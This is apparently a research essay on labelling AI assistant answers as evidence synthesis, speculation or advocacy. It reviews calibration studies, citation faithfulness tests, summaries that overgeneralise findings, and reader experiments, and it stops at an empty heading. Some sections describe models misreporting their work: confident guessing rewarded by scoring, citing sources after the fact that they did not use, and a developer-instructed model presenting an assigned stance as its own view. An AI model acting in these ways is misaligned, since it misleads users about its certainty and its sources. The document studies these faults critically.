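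However, a conversation also contains clues about the kind of answer being given. Someone who asks for the best case against free buses expects a one-sided reply, and the word "should" usually signals a recommendation. But when the user posts the answer elsewhere, the request isn't included, and users cannot see what the company running the assistant has told it to do. So the premise is still fairly sound. It is less certain that a label would make up for the missing clues, because an assistant that mistakes satire for reporting will probably label its summary "evidence synthesis".

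The system is clearly better placed than the reader to label an answer in some ways, because it has a record of what the assistant searched for, which documents came back and what instructions it received, while the reader sees only the finished text. That record helps most with speculation, since it shows whether a search found anything. It helps less with synthesis, which can fail because of what the assistant leaves out. For example, ChatGPT told a user at VRT, a Belgian broadcaster, that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that researchers analysed in 2024. According to the source it cited, only 29 of those events had enough data for a verdict. The relevant share was therefore 25 of 29, or 86%, not the 11% that ChatGPT's sentence suggested. Because ChatGPT had cited the page with the missing number, it could easily have labelled the sentence as sound synthesis.

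Four extra words of labelling are hardly a burden in a short answer, but an answer with 60 claims would need 60 labels, and readers may stop noticing them. AI companies also have commercial reasons to keep answers smooth. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for March 2026 describe an update to a ChatGPT model, GPT-5.3 Instant, that cut unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing" because both can interrupt a conversation. OpenAI presented the change as a response to user feedback.

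Supporters can reply that labels need not clutter the page. One Forethought design would attach machine-readable metadata to every claim. Software would break a document into individual claims and tag each one by context, by originality (whether the claim is new or repeats an established source) and by objectivity (whether it concerns a clear factual question or is a personal opinion). It would then trace citations back to the original data, calculate a reliability score at each step and check for circular citations. Readers would see ordinary text, and could point at a claim to open a summary of why it seems reliable or contested.

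This solves the clutter, but mostly by making the labels easy to ignore. Forethought expects that most people won't care enough to seek out such tools, and suggests building them into platforms people already use or aiming them at experts who help others. Its tags also don't match the three genres, since they separate fact from opinion but have no category for speculation or for true statements chosen to persuade. The proposal therefore supports metadata in general more than genre labels. Because it also traces sources and scores reliability, people who would rather see confidence and sources could cite it in support of their view too.

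### Confidence and sources without genres

The main argument for this design is that three categories leave out information readers could use. A finding from 40 large studies and a finding from two small ones would both carry the label "evidence synthesis". "Speculation" would cover both a careful inference from local data and a wild guess. Most answers also mix genres, often within a sentence, as the bus answer does. A confidence level helps readers decide whether a claim is worth checking, and a source lets them check it. Yezza and colleagues similarly ask that the assistant source every key claim and convey how certain each statement is.

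The mid-2025 assistants often cited sources badly. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF precise figures on Chinese exports that appeared in neither of the two sources it cited. Perplexity listed 19 links with its answer on the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar but referred to only three of them. Gemini gave each of 11 bird flu symptoms its own source, mostly separate pages from the US Centers for Disease Control, although a single page covered all the main symptoms. Better software could prevent such faults, so they are a weak argument against the design itself.

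Confidence figures raise a harder problem because they imply that the system can tell 95% from 90%. In a design pattern for AI products, Microsoft advises making a number only as precise as the system's performance. If the assistant can only sort its claims into strong and weak, "95% sure" overstates its precision, and "fairly sure" would be more accurate. The design would then lose some of the detail that made it appealing.

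Notes on single claims also cannot reveal what an answer omits. Each of the 23 reviews of heart-disease diets that cited only the favourable Oslo trial could have given a real source and a justified confidence level for every sentence and still left readers with a slanted picture. The label "evidence synthesis" would not have exposed the omission either, but by using it, the reviewers would have committed themselves to having looked at the evidence as a whole, and critics could have held them to that. This is an advantage of genre labels, because a slanted choice of true facts is hard for readers to notice.

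### Leaving it to the sentence

When Raemon suggested a status field for LessWrong posts in 2018, one commenter's advice was to "just be a better writer" and deal with a post's status in the text. A reason given in a later comment was that people work out what they really mean by finding words that fit their degree of doubt. Sarah Constantin, by contrast, had found that choosing modest words got in the way of thinking.

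On a forum with thousands of amateur authors, adding a field is easier than getting everyone to write better. But a company that trains an AI model is in effect training one writer who answers millions of people, so asking for better writing is more reasonable. Forethought sketches a test for this called "pedantic mode". Software would list every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model's answer, then compare each with sources. The model would lose points for any statement that a reader could take in a false sense. For example, a reader might conclude from "Ridership rose in most cities that abolished fares" that free travel caused the rise. If the cities had also added new routes that year, the model would lose points unless it mentioned them. Forethought would also penalise hedges that hide what the model is claiming, so the model could not pass by adding "might"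 to every claim.

Plain wording keeps the status in the sentence when someone copies it, and readers don't have to learn a scheme. But ordinary words have no agreed values, as Kent found with "a serious possibility". Software also can't easily filter or count phrases that change from one answer to the next, which makes it harder to check whether an assistant uses them consistently. Microsoft recommends conveying uncertainty through wording when, among other things, the stakes are low and the user has no interest in precise performance figures. A question about free buses might meet those conditions, but one about a child's dose of paracetamol would not.

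Plain wording also does not protect against a slanted selection of evidence. An advocate can write a page of clear, true and well-hedged sentences and leave out everything that counts against their position.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI mostly relies on wording. Its *Model Spec* (October 2025), which sets out how its models should behave, asks a model to express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could have serious consequences. The model should use everyday phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. If it is unsure about a large part of an answer, it can add a note beside that part or at the end.

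OpenAI also ranks a confident right answer as the best outcome, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. An assistant that called every answer speculation would therefore do better on this ranking when it was wrong, but worse when it was right.

When a user asks for the model's opinion, the model should present it as subjective, without expressing uncertainty about it. This fits the distinction between an answer's genre and its confidence, because a recommendation is not a factual claim made with low confidence. The model must also never steer users towards its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or omission.

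OpenAI's default on contested questions is to set out the main views fairly. One of its examples is "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" The approved reply covers the benefits, then the objections, and ends by describing the decision as a balance between revenue, efficiency and fairness. A model that treated free buses the same way would drop the sentence urging the council to scrap fares, so it would have no advocacy to label.

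OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented a first draft in 2024 whose defaults included "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The 2025 version allows most persuasion on request, and its examples show no fixed rule about labelling it as advocacy. The approved reply to a user who wants an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys begins arguing immediately, but the reply to a user who wants an argument that Stalin was a good leader first introduces what follows as an argument and mentions the millions of deaths.

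The user may also not know that the model was told to take a side, as OpenAI acknowledges in another of its examples. A developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the approved reply begins "No." OpenAI generally allows developers to give such instructions, though its usage policies forbid some forms of deliberate deception.

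OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, which keeps any shift "transparent and legible". But when a developer writes that instruction, the people using the developer's app can't see it. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose. The case for an advocacy label therefore looks strongest in other companies' products, where neither careful wording nor a list of sources would reveal the instruction.

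OpenAI has revised the document twice since October 2025. The December 2025 update mainly added principles for teenage users. The August 18, 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises in a question and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI's summaries of these changes don't mention genre labels. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully behave as the document says they should.

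### How much text one label should cover

A single label for a whole answer works when the user has asked for one kind of text, such as a literature summary or a debate speech. But any single label on the bus answer would be wrong about two of its three sentences.

Labelling each claim is the most precise option, but someone has to decide what counts as a claim. The second bus sentence contains at least three claims: that most drivers live beyond the bus lines, that free buses would not reduce traffic much, and that the first explains the second. The first is a survey finding and the other two are inferences. Even if an assistant labels each claim correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong label (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Readers who notice one wrong label may stop trusting the others.

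Labelling paragraphs rather than sentences is a reasonable compromise for long answers. The assistant could group its findings, guesses and recommendations under separate headings, so readers would see three labels instead of 60. But grouping moves a recommendation away from the facts behind it. Someone who reads only the last paragraph of a long answer about buses would find the advice without the warning that traffic may stay the same. Headings would be excessive in an answer as short as the original one, where the wording of each sentence can show whether it is a finding, a guess or a recommendation.

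### Who assigns the label

The model is the obvious candidate to write the label. It can include one in its answer with almost no extra computation, and the surrounding software can supply facts such as whether a search took place. But if the model's assessment of the evidence is wrong, its label will tend to be wrong in the same direction, as with the 219 weather events.

The deployer, the company that offers the assistant to the public, has information that the model may lack. A bus operator's chatbot might favour free fares because of a sentence in its instructions, or because the operator gave it only favourable studies to search. The operator could declare this once for the whole product, but a company that wants to persuade people quietly has the most to lose from a label.

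A tool on the reader's side avoids that conflict of interest. Forethought's version, called "rhetoric highlighting", would run wherever people read. It would identify a text's explicit and implied claims, fetch the cited passages and other background, and check for problems such as loaded language, selective quotation, buried assumptions and misused statistics. It would then underline the problems most worth the reader's attention and explain each in one line. Writers could run the same tool on their own drafts. The tool would flag signs of advocacy without classifying the text, and it would have to rely on the text and whatever it could look up, since it would have no access to the assistant's searches or instructions.

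The tool could be expensive. Forethought assumes a person who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page, and a tool that calls a language model five times per sentence. At 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per call, an hour of reading uses 3 million tokens. At late-2025 prices, this would cost at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. The three sentences about buses would use 15,000 tokens, costing half a cent at the lowest estimate, or 50 cents if an hour costs $100.

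Forethought points out that checking a text is easier to justify when many people will read it. One check of a newspaper article may serve 100,000 readers, while a check of an assistant's answer usually serves one. Rhetoric highlighting therefore suits what the resident posts on the forum better than the private conversation it came from.

The candidate labellers have different strengths, so the three genres need not share one. Search records are the best evidence that a claim is speculation. The deployer is best placed to declare advocacy, at least when it is honest. Someone outside should judge whether a synthesis is fair, because they can look for the studies it left out.

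### The questions that divide the three views

All three groups want readers to be able to tell findings from guesses, and much of their disagreement would disappear if certain facts were known:

- How accurately can models label their own claims, and are they better at judging genre or at judging how likely they are to be right? Wrong labels would favour plain wording, or a labeller other than the model.
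- Do readers notice labels, confidence levels and hedges, and do they check the right claims as a result? If they notice only what is in the sentence, metadata will mostly serve software and experts.
- Does learning that a text aims to persuade make people read it more critically? If it makes little difference, the "advocacy" label loses much of its point.
- Do speakers become more careless once they can call a claim "speculation"? If so, labelling every answer could lower the quality of the answers themselves.

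## Whether models can label their own output correctly

To label an answer correctly, a model has to estimate its confidence in each claim, identify what the claim is based on, and recognise when it is arguing for a side. It can do one of these correctly and fail at another. For example, an assistant might correctly put its confidence in the guess about free buses and traffic at only 60%, but wrongly describe the guess as the finding of a transport study.

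The evidence on whether models can label the genre of their own output is indirect. Researchers have measured confidence best, because they can compare it with how often a model is right or repeats an answer. To test what claims rest on, they have mainly examined citations and summaries. The closest work on advocacy sorts sentences into reports and opinions. In none of these studies did researchers ask a model to label its own sentences as evidence synthesis, speculation or advocacy and then compare its labels with those of people who had seen its searches and instructions.

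### What a model's hedges mean

OpenAI asks its models to express doubt in everyday phrases such as "I think". These phrases help a reader only if the model consistently uses each one for roughly the same degree of doubt. Faithful calibration is the match between the confidence a model expresses in words and its internal confidence. Ordinary calibration compares confidence with accuracy. If a model's stated and internal confidence are both high but its answers are often wrong, it has good faithful calibration and poor ordinary calibration.

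Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, gave models a generous version of this test. They did not require "perhaps" to mean what people take it to mean. A model could use "perhaps" for claims it was 90% sure of, as long as it did so consistently, since readers could in principle learn the code. The method has four steps, shown here with invented numbers:

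1. The model answers a question, using at most one hedge per sentence where it is unsure.
2. It answers the same question several more times, and another language model checks which of the new answers contradict each sentence of the original. If two out of ten do, the model's internal confidence in that sentence is 0.8.
3. The researchers average these figures for each hedge. If "I think" appears in sentences with internal confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its value is 0.7. (In the study, a hedge had to appear at least ten times to count.)
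4. They use that value to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. If a new "I think" sentence has an internal confidence of 0.5, the error is 0.2.

Liu and Cohan applied this to 13 models and 11 sets of questions. When the new sentences came from the same set of questions, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. When they came from a different set, it rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Some of the results are below. The last column shows how much the values of a model's hedges vary, measured as their standard deviation divided by their mean.

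| Model | Error within a task | Error across tasks | Spread of hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Someone who learned from one kind of question that GPT-5's "probably" meant about 80% would typically be off by 26 percentage points on another kind. Gemini-3.1-Pro looks much better, but its hedges all mean nearly the same thing. If their average value were 0.8, a spread of 0.08 would put a typical hedge only about 0.06 away from it. Readers can therefore predict the model's confidence easily, but they learn very little from which hedge it chose.

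Liu and Cohan also checked whether models ranked their hedges in the same order from task to task, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 0.86, but its score fell to 0.39 when sentences with no hedge were excluded. Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27, though one of the smallest models, Qwen3-1.7B, kept its score. Most models could tell a claim that needed a hedge from one that didn't, but they were much less consistent about which hedge to use. The hedges of larger models did tend to fall into a few separate bands of confidence. Telling models that they had good access to their own uncertainty didn't help, and the hedges moved closer together in all four models tested this way.

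This method measures how consistent a model is, not whether it is right. A model that has learned a wrong date and repeats it every time gets an internal confidence of 1.

### Whether confident answers are more often right

Results differ sharply between models and tasks. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked models from four open families how confident they were in their answers. They measured the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ratings would score 0.5. The four families scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so they tended to give wrong answers higher ratings than right ones. Their confidence was highest when they made up something plausible, such as a description of a syndrome with an invented name.

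Stronger models did better on a different task. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models up to 16 experimental results from published biology and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 had an AUC of 0.752 and GPT-5.6-Sol 0.737, so both usually ranked true hypotheses above false ones. But their probabilities were poor. The researchers scored each probability by its squared difference from the outcome (1 if the hypothesis was true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses were true, and neither model did significantly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

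A model can rank hypotheses well even when its probabilities are inaccurate. Suppose a model gives 30% to every true hypothesis and 10% to every false one. It ranks every true hypothesis above every false one, but its squared errors are 0.49 for the true ones and 0.01 for the false ones, which average 0.25. Like the real models' probabilities, its probabilities are too low overall, but a reader who knew this could still use its ranking.

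Igoe and colleagues trained an open model by rewarding it for low squared error, which made its probabilities much more accurate. When they trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed reasonably well calibrated, but most of its skill at telling true hypotheses from false ones did not carry over. A company could therefore train an assistant to give reasonably well-calibrated probabilities without making it a good judge of unfamiliar subjects.

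The models in the two studies differed in their access to evidence as well as in strength. Igoe's models had the evidence in front of them, while Mason and Anand's often had to rely on memory. An assistant may be better at judging documents it has just retrieved than what it seems to remember, which would be a reason to hedge more heavily in answers written without a search.

### Why models guess

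A model may sound sure because sounding sure has earned higher scores. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". On 100 questions where a model has a 20% chance of being right, it can expect 20 points from guessing and none from saying "I don't know". A developer who keeps whichever version of the model scores highest will tend to keep the one that guesses. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing on the same questions would lose 60 points on average, and answering would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

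Training has a similar problem when whoever rewards the answers can't check them. Mason and Anand imagine a user asking what a Dr Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study of mitochondrial decay. The model should report the study if it exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. A supervisor who sees only the text and has no practical way to look for the study will reward a true summary and an invented one equally. Mason and Anand proved that no training method can then teach the model to answer in one case and decline in the other. They add that supervisors who can't check usually prefer a plausible answer to none, which favours invention. The proof doesn't apply where checking is practical, and people preparing training examples often have time to look things up.

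Better incentives would not remove every confident error. A model that can detect when it is guessing could label the guess as speculation, but it may also have learned something false with no sign of the error, and it would present that as fact.

### Whether the cited source produced the claim

A model can give a correct answer and cite a page that confirms it without having used that page. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model also relied on the source to produce it. Suppose a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. If it writes this from memory and then cites a retrieved page that confirms it, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it instead cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there,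 the citation is both incorrect and unfaithful.

Wallat and colleagues tested how often Command R+, which Cohere built to answer from retrieved documents, matches words in this way. They took a few words from a statement in one of its answers, added them to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The added words provided no evidence, so a model that cited what it had used should have ignored them. Command R+ cited the altered passage 57% of the time when it had originally considered the passage relevant but not cited it, and 12% of the time when the passage came from an unrelated document.

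*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a much smaller open model. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of an old Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still among its documents. This happened with between 9% and 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and with 3% on a set based on other web pages. The model, prompt and scoring all differed from the earlier study, so neither 57% nor 15% is a general rate for AI assistants.

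Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other teams had made by training this model with rewards for correct final answers. The training hadn't made the citations any more faithful, and the experiment was large enough to very probably detect a change of seven percentage points. An assistant may therefore get better at answering without getting better at reporting where its answers come from.

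A correct but unfaithful citation supports the claim, but the assistant didn't base the claim on it. This is a problem for the label "evidence synthesis", which implies that the evidence shaped the answer. Suppose an assistant remembers from its training that free fares raise ridership, writes that down, and attaches a review afterwards. The answer might have been the same if the review had found the opposite. One way to test for this is to change a fact in the source and see whether the answer changes too. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, which describes a labelling scheme that computes its labels from scores, reports five such cases, and all five answers used the new fact. This is encouraging, but five cases are very few, and the larger test they belonged to hadn't been completed.

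Software records avoid relying on the model's own account, but a trustworthy record should store the text that the model received. For each of 221 questions in one KLM experiment, the software selected a document containing the answer, but in 118 cases it cut out the answer when shortening the text to fit the model's input. A log of retrieved documents would have shown a successful search every time. After the developers repaired the software, the answer reached the model in all 221 cases. Even a record of the text the model received doesn't prove that the model used it.

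Everyday assistants also have simpler problems with sources. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 31% of answers had sourcing problems in the 2025 audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes more recent tests, in which the UK fact-checking charity's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and rated the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. They found that the chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

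### Summaries that go further than the study

Even when a model uses a source, its answer may go beyond what the source supports. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes. In the free-bus example, suppose the original says, "Ridership rose in 9 of the 12 cities." A summary might drop the number and write about free buses in general. It might switch to the present tense, as in "Free buses raise ridership", so that the finding seems to hold everywhere and now. Or it might turn the finding into advice, such as "Cities should scrap fares."

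The models most often dropped a quantity. But the change from finding to advice matters most for genre labels, because it turns evidence synthesis into a recommendation while the assistant still appears to be summarising.

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the researchers told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. The same instruction increased the number for five of the six models that received it with these abstracts. For the sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number fell from 31 to 24. Claude models stayed closest to the originals overall. The researchers also compared the models' summaries of 100 full-length medical articles with summaries of the same articles that human experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times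 higher in the models' summaries.

Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from the original text, which aren't always errors, because some of the original researchers may have been more cautious than their data required. The models they tested also date from early 2025 or before, though it isn't clear that newer ones have fixed the problem. *Generics in science communication* (2026) still advises caution with summaries by ChatGPT-5, because they may be broader than the scientists who did the research would accept. It also warns that models may not allow for publication bias, the tendency of studies that found no effect to go unpublished. A faithful summary of every published study of free buses could still be too favourable if cities with disappointing results had published nothing.

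Full Fact found a similar fault outside science. Some rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and several chatbots described one nation's rules as if they applied across the UK. A model could label such an answer "evidence synthesis", and a reader in Scotland would still not learn that the rule was English. Asking models to be accurate has also had poor results, which is another reason to doubt that asking them to label their claims carefully would be enough.

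### Recognising a stance

Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, come closest to testing whether anyone can sort a model's sentences by genre. They put 104 questions to eight models and worded each question five ways, sometimes asking what experts generally believe and sometimes asking for the model's personal position. Two other language models sorted every sentence of the answers into three classes: reports of facts or of other people's views, statements of the speaker's own stance, and filler. A sentence counted as a report or a stance only if both models put it in that class.

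All eight models took more of a stance when asked for their own position than when asked about expert opinion, but the increase varied widely. The share of classified sentences that took a stance rose by 55 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B and by 9 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Asking a model to map the range of opinions reduced stance-taking about as much as asking what experts think. Some models took more of a stance when the user called the matter clear-cut and asked whether they agreed than when the user just asked for their view.

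When asked only "what is your take?", most models took a stance in 27% to 48% of their sentences but hardly ever used phrases such as "I think". Software that looked for such phrases would have missed these opinions. But the question invites an opinion, so this doesn't show that models add their views to answers when nobody has asked for them.

Nobody has checked the two judges against human readers, and Liu and Ren could not report how often the judges disagreed because the software hadn't recorded it. One judge also came from the same family as three of the models it judged. The sixfold difference between Gemma and Gemini is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

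A stance also differs from advocacy, since someone can say "I find the old buses prettier" without trying to persuade anyone. Conversely, the 23 heart-disease reviews that cited only the favourable trial could consist almost entirely of report sentences, so a classifier that reads one sentence at a time would miss their slant. The classes also leave out speculation. A judge would have to call "Free buses might not reduce traffic much" a report or a stance, although it is a guess about a fact.

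A model could in principle report an instruction to write a one-sided essay or promote a product, because the instruction is in the text it received. If a slant comes from the model's training, that text contains no such instruction to report.

### Labels computed from scores

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* assigns labels using fixed thresholds instead of asking the model to choose one. The labels include "speculative", for evidence scores below 0.05, and "contested", for inferences with an evidence score of at least 0.20 and a coherence score below 0.40. The software checks its rules in a fixed order and applies the first label that fits.

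The thresholds are clear, but they produce odd results. Suppose two inferences both have a coherence score of 0.30, well below the limit for "contested". If their evidence scores are 0.25 and 0.15, only the first is labelled "contested". The second doesn't qualify as "speculative" either, so it is labelled "outdated", "probable" or "uncertain", depending on its other scores. A reader who sees "uncertain" would not learn that the inference's coherence score was as low as that of the "contested" one.

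The developers have not yet tested whether these labels fit the claims they are attached to. They did test a related score, which measures how many words a claim shares with its source. The system records this score, but it does not affect the labels, according to an October 2026 review by the developer who built the software. The developers had registered in advance that the score should distinguish claims the source does not address from claims it contradicts, with an AUC of at least 0.65. The AUC was 0.008. When each of the 12 unaddressed claims was paired with each of the 64 contradicted ones, the unaddressed claim had the higher score in only about six of the 768 pairs.

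If a source contains the sentence "Bus ridership rose by 12%", the claim "Bus ridership fell by 12%" contradicts it but shares almost all of its words. A claim about parking shares almost none. Reversing the score would separate contradicted claims from unrelated ones nearly perfectly, but it wouldn't identify false claims, because true claims share the source's words too. In the developers' examples, contradicted claims had a higher average score than supported ones, 0.89 against 0.78.

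The developers also built a program that looks for contradictions by comparing numbers, dates, names and negations. On claims written to test it, the program found 52 of 59 contradictions. On real answers, it flagged only 19 of the 59 that contained inventions, and it wrongly flagged 34 of the 137 sound ones. At those rates, if 100 of every 1,000 answers contained an invention, the program would flag about 32 of them along with 223 sound answers. Only one flag in eight would be right, slightly better than the one in ten expected from picking answers at random.

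Both of the paper's authors, Ozturk and Aydiner, are affiliated with Nage AI, which develops the software, and no outside group has repeated their tests. They deserve credit for publishing such poor results. The results show that a precise threshold is of little use until someone has tested what the score measures, and that good performance on constructed examples may not carry over to real answers. A better checker may still be possible, since comparing words is a crude method.

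### What an assistant could label now

Models could use coarse confidence labels today. Liu and Cohan's results support distinguishing claims that a model states plainly from claims that it hedges, with perhaps a level or two in between for larger models. They don't support an eight-word vocabulary like Branwen's. Percentages make sense only where a company has trained and tested the model on similar questions, as Igoe and colleagues did in biology.

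For the "speculation" label, software could use its search records to add "no source consulted" or "no matching study found" to the traffic guess. The model would still have to explain how it got from the survey of where drivers live to a traffic forecast, and readers would have to judge that step.

The label "evidence synthesis" needs a separate check, in which someone searches for missing studies and compares the summary with the original source to see whether it claims more than the study did. Since nobody can check every answer this thoroughly, companies could use signals from inside the model to decide which answers to check. Mason and Anand measured how evenly a model spread probability over possible next words. This predicted which answers were wrong with an AUC of 0.757, better than any method that used the text alone. However, it failed on citations, where the probabilities were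 more concentrated for invented references than for real ones, so software should look up every reference whatever the signal shows.

Neither models labelling their own output nor sentence classifiers can identify advocacy well enough yet, except when someone has openly asked for a one-sided text. The assistant can then repeat the request above its answer, for example "You asked for the best case against free buses."

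## How readers respond to confidence and source labels

An accurate label helps only if readers notice it and act on it. Most of the relevant experiments tested notices about confidence or sources rather than genre labels. The results apply fairly well to "speculation", which warns readers much as "I'm not sure" does, and to "evidence synthesis", which prompts them to check the studies, as a list of links does. They apply poorly to "advocacy" because researchers usually chose questions with a right answer, such as a drug dose or a capital city, so that they could count how often people accepted a wrong one. Recommendations can't be scored this way. Readers told that a passage is advocacy should also look for what the writer left out, and these experiments didn't measure whether they do.

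### What people take "85% confident" to mean

Warren, Augenstein and colleagues began their study of chatbot indicators by interviewing eight American users aged 16 to 29. The participants saw mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with indicators such as "high confidence" or "85%". All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood confidence in different ways, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. The left column below lists their interpretations, and the right column gives the behaviour that would sensibly follow from each.

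| What "85% confident" seems to mean | What the reader would do next |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Check it if a 15% risk of error is too high |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | Look for the faulty part |
| The answer closely matches its sources, or the sources agree | Ask whether the sources are any good |
| The chatbot has already checked the answer | Nothing |

The last reading is the most dangerous. One interviewee took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified" and saw no need to check again.

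The researchers then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. For health advice, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes. About 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, mostly by searching online or reviewing the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods. So people say they want confidence labels, but they don't often seek that information themselves.

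### An experiment with 5,151 people

For the experiment, the researchers showed each of 5,151 American AI users a single screenshot of a chatbot conversation. They assigned people at random to one of six conditions:

- no indicator
- a "high" or "low" confidence label under the answer, with a "Learn more" link
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- the high or low rating in a more prominent chat bubble
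- icons showing the sources
- source icons plus a sentence in the answer, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach" or a suggestion to double-check.

The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block in a physics problem, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. In half of the conditions, the answer was wrong. The wrong plant advice was to water every day, the wrong calculation multiplied instead of dividing, and the wrong starting dose was five times too high. Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

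Participants rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale. Answers with a high-confidence indicator averaged 3.77 and those with a low-confidence indicator averaged 3.62, although the indicators were unrelated to whether the answers were correct. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the indicators affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

The type of indicator made little difference. Accuracy ratings did not differ reliably between any two of the six conditions. Labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. Participants rated the medical answers as less accurate and less trustworthy than the others.

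Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared. This is only weak evidence against indicators, because readers need them before they know. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when the answer proved right and fell by 1.42 when it proved wrong. It fell most when the wrong answer had come with high confidence. Augenstein and colleagues suggest that developers may therefore do better to err towards low confidence. That would protect the chatbot's reputation, but it might also lead people to reject right answers. The experiment couldn't detect this because participants didn't have to make any decisions. For example, a rating of 3 out of 5 for the labetalol answer doesn't show whether the participant would have taken the dose.

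### Less trust or better-placed trust

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Without a label, a reader accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that either of two labels would reduce the number of accepted answers from 90 to 70.

| | Right answers accepted (out of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 72 | 18 |
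| The same warning on every answer | 56 | 14 |
| A warning mostly on wrong answers | 66 | 4 |

With the blanket warning, the reader avoids four errors but rejects 16 right answers, while with the targeted one, the reader avoids 14 errors and rejects six right answers. Both labels might still get the same score on a questionnaire about trust. The balance also depends on how accurate the assistant is. If it got only 50 questions right, the same blanket warning would lead the reader to reject ten right answers and avoid ten errors. A reader who rejects a right answer and then looks it up may find it again and lose only the time.

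Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured decisions of this kind in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine based on Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Half of these answers were wrong. In one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The table shows how often participants answered correctly, as estimated by the researchers' statistical models.

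| | All questions | Questions the AI got right | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 74% | 78% | 65% |
| AI answers without hedges | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| Half with impersonal hedges | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| Half with first-person hedges | 73% | 90% | 48% |

First-person hedges improved the overall score, while the smaller gain from impersonal ones could be due to chance. On the questions the AI got right, neither kind seems to have lowered people's accuracy on average. But within the impersonal group, people got 95% of these questions right when the AI's answer had no hedge and only 83% when it had one.

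These hedges appeared on right and wrong answers alike, so readers couldn't use them to tell which answers to doubt. They helped because half of the answers were wrong and people could search the web. With an assistant that was right 95% of the time, the same hedges might well do more harm than good. They also had a commercial drawback, since people who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system again.

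The experiment is also a reason to be wary of surveys that ask people whether they check sources. Participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two-thirds of the questions, but they had clicked a link for only about a third. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources.

### When readers have nowhere else to look

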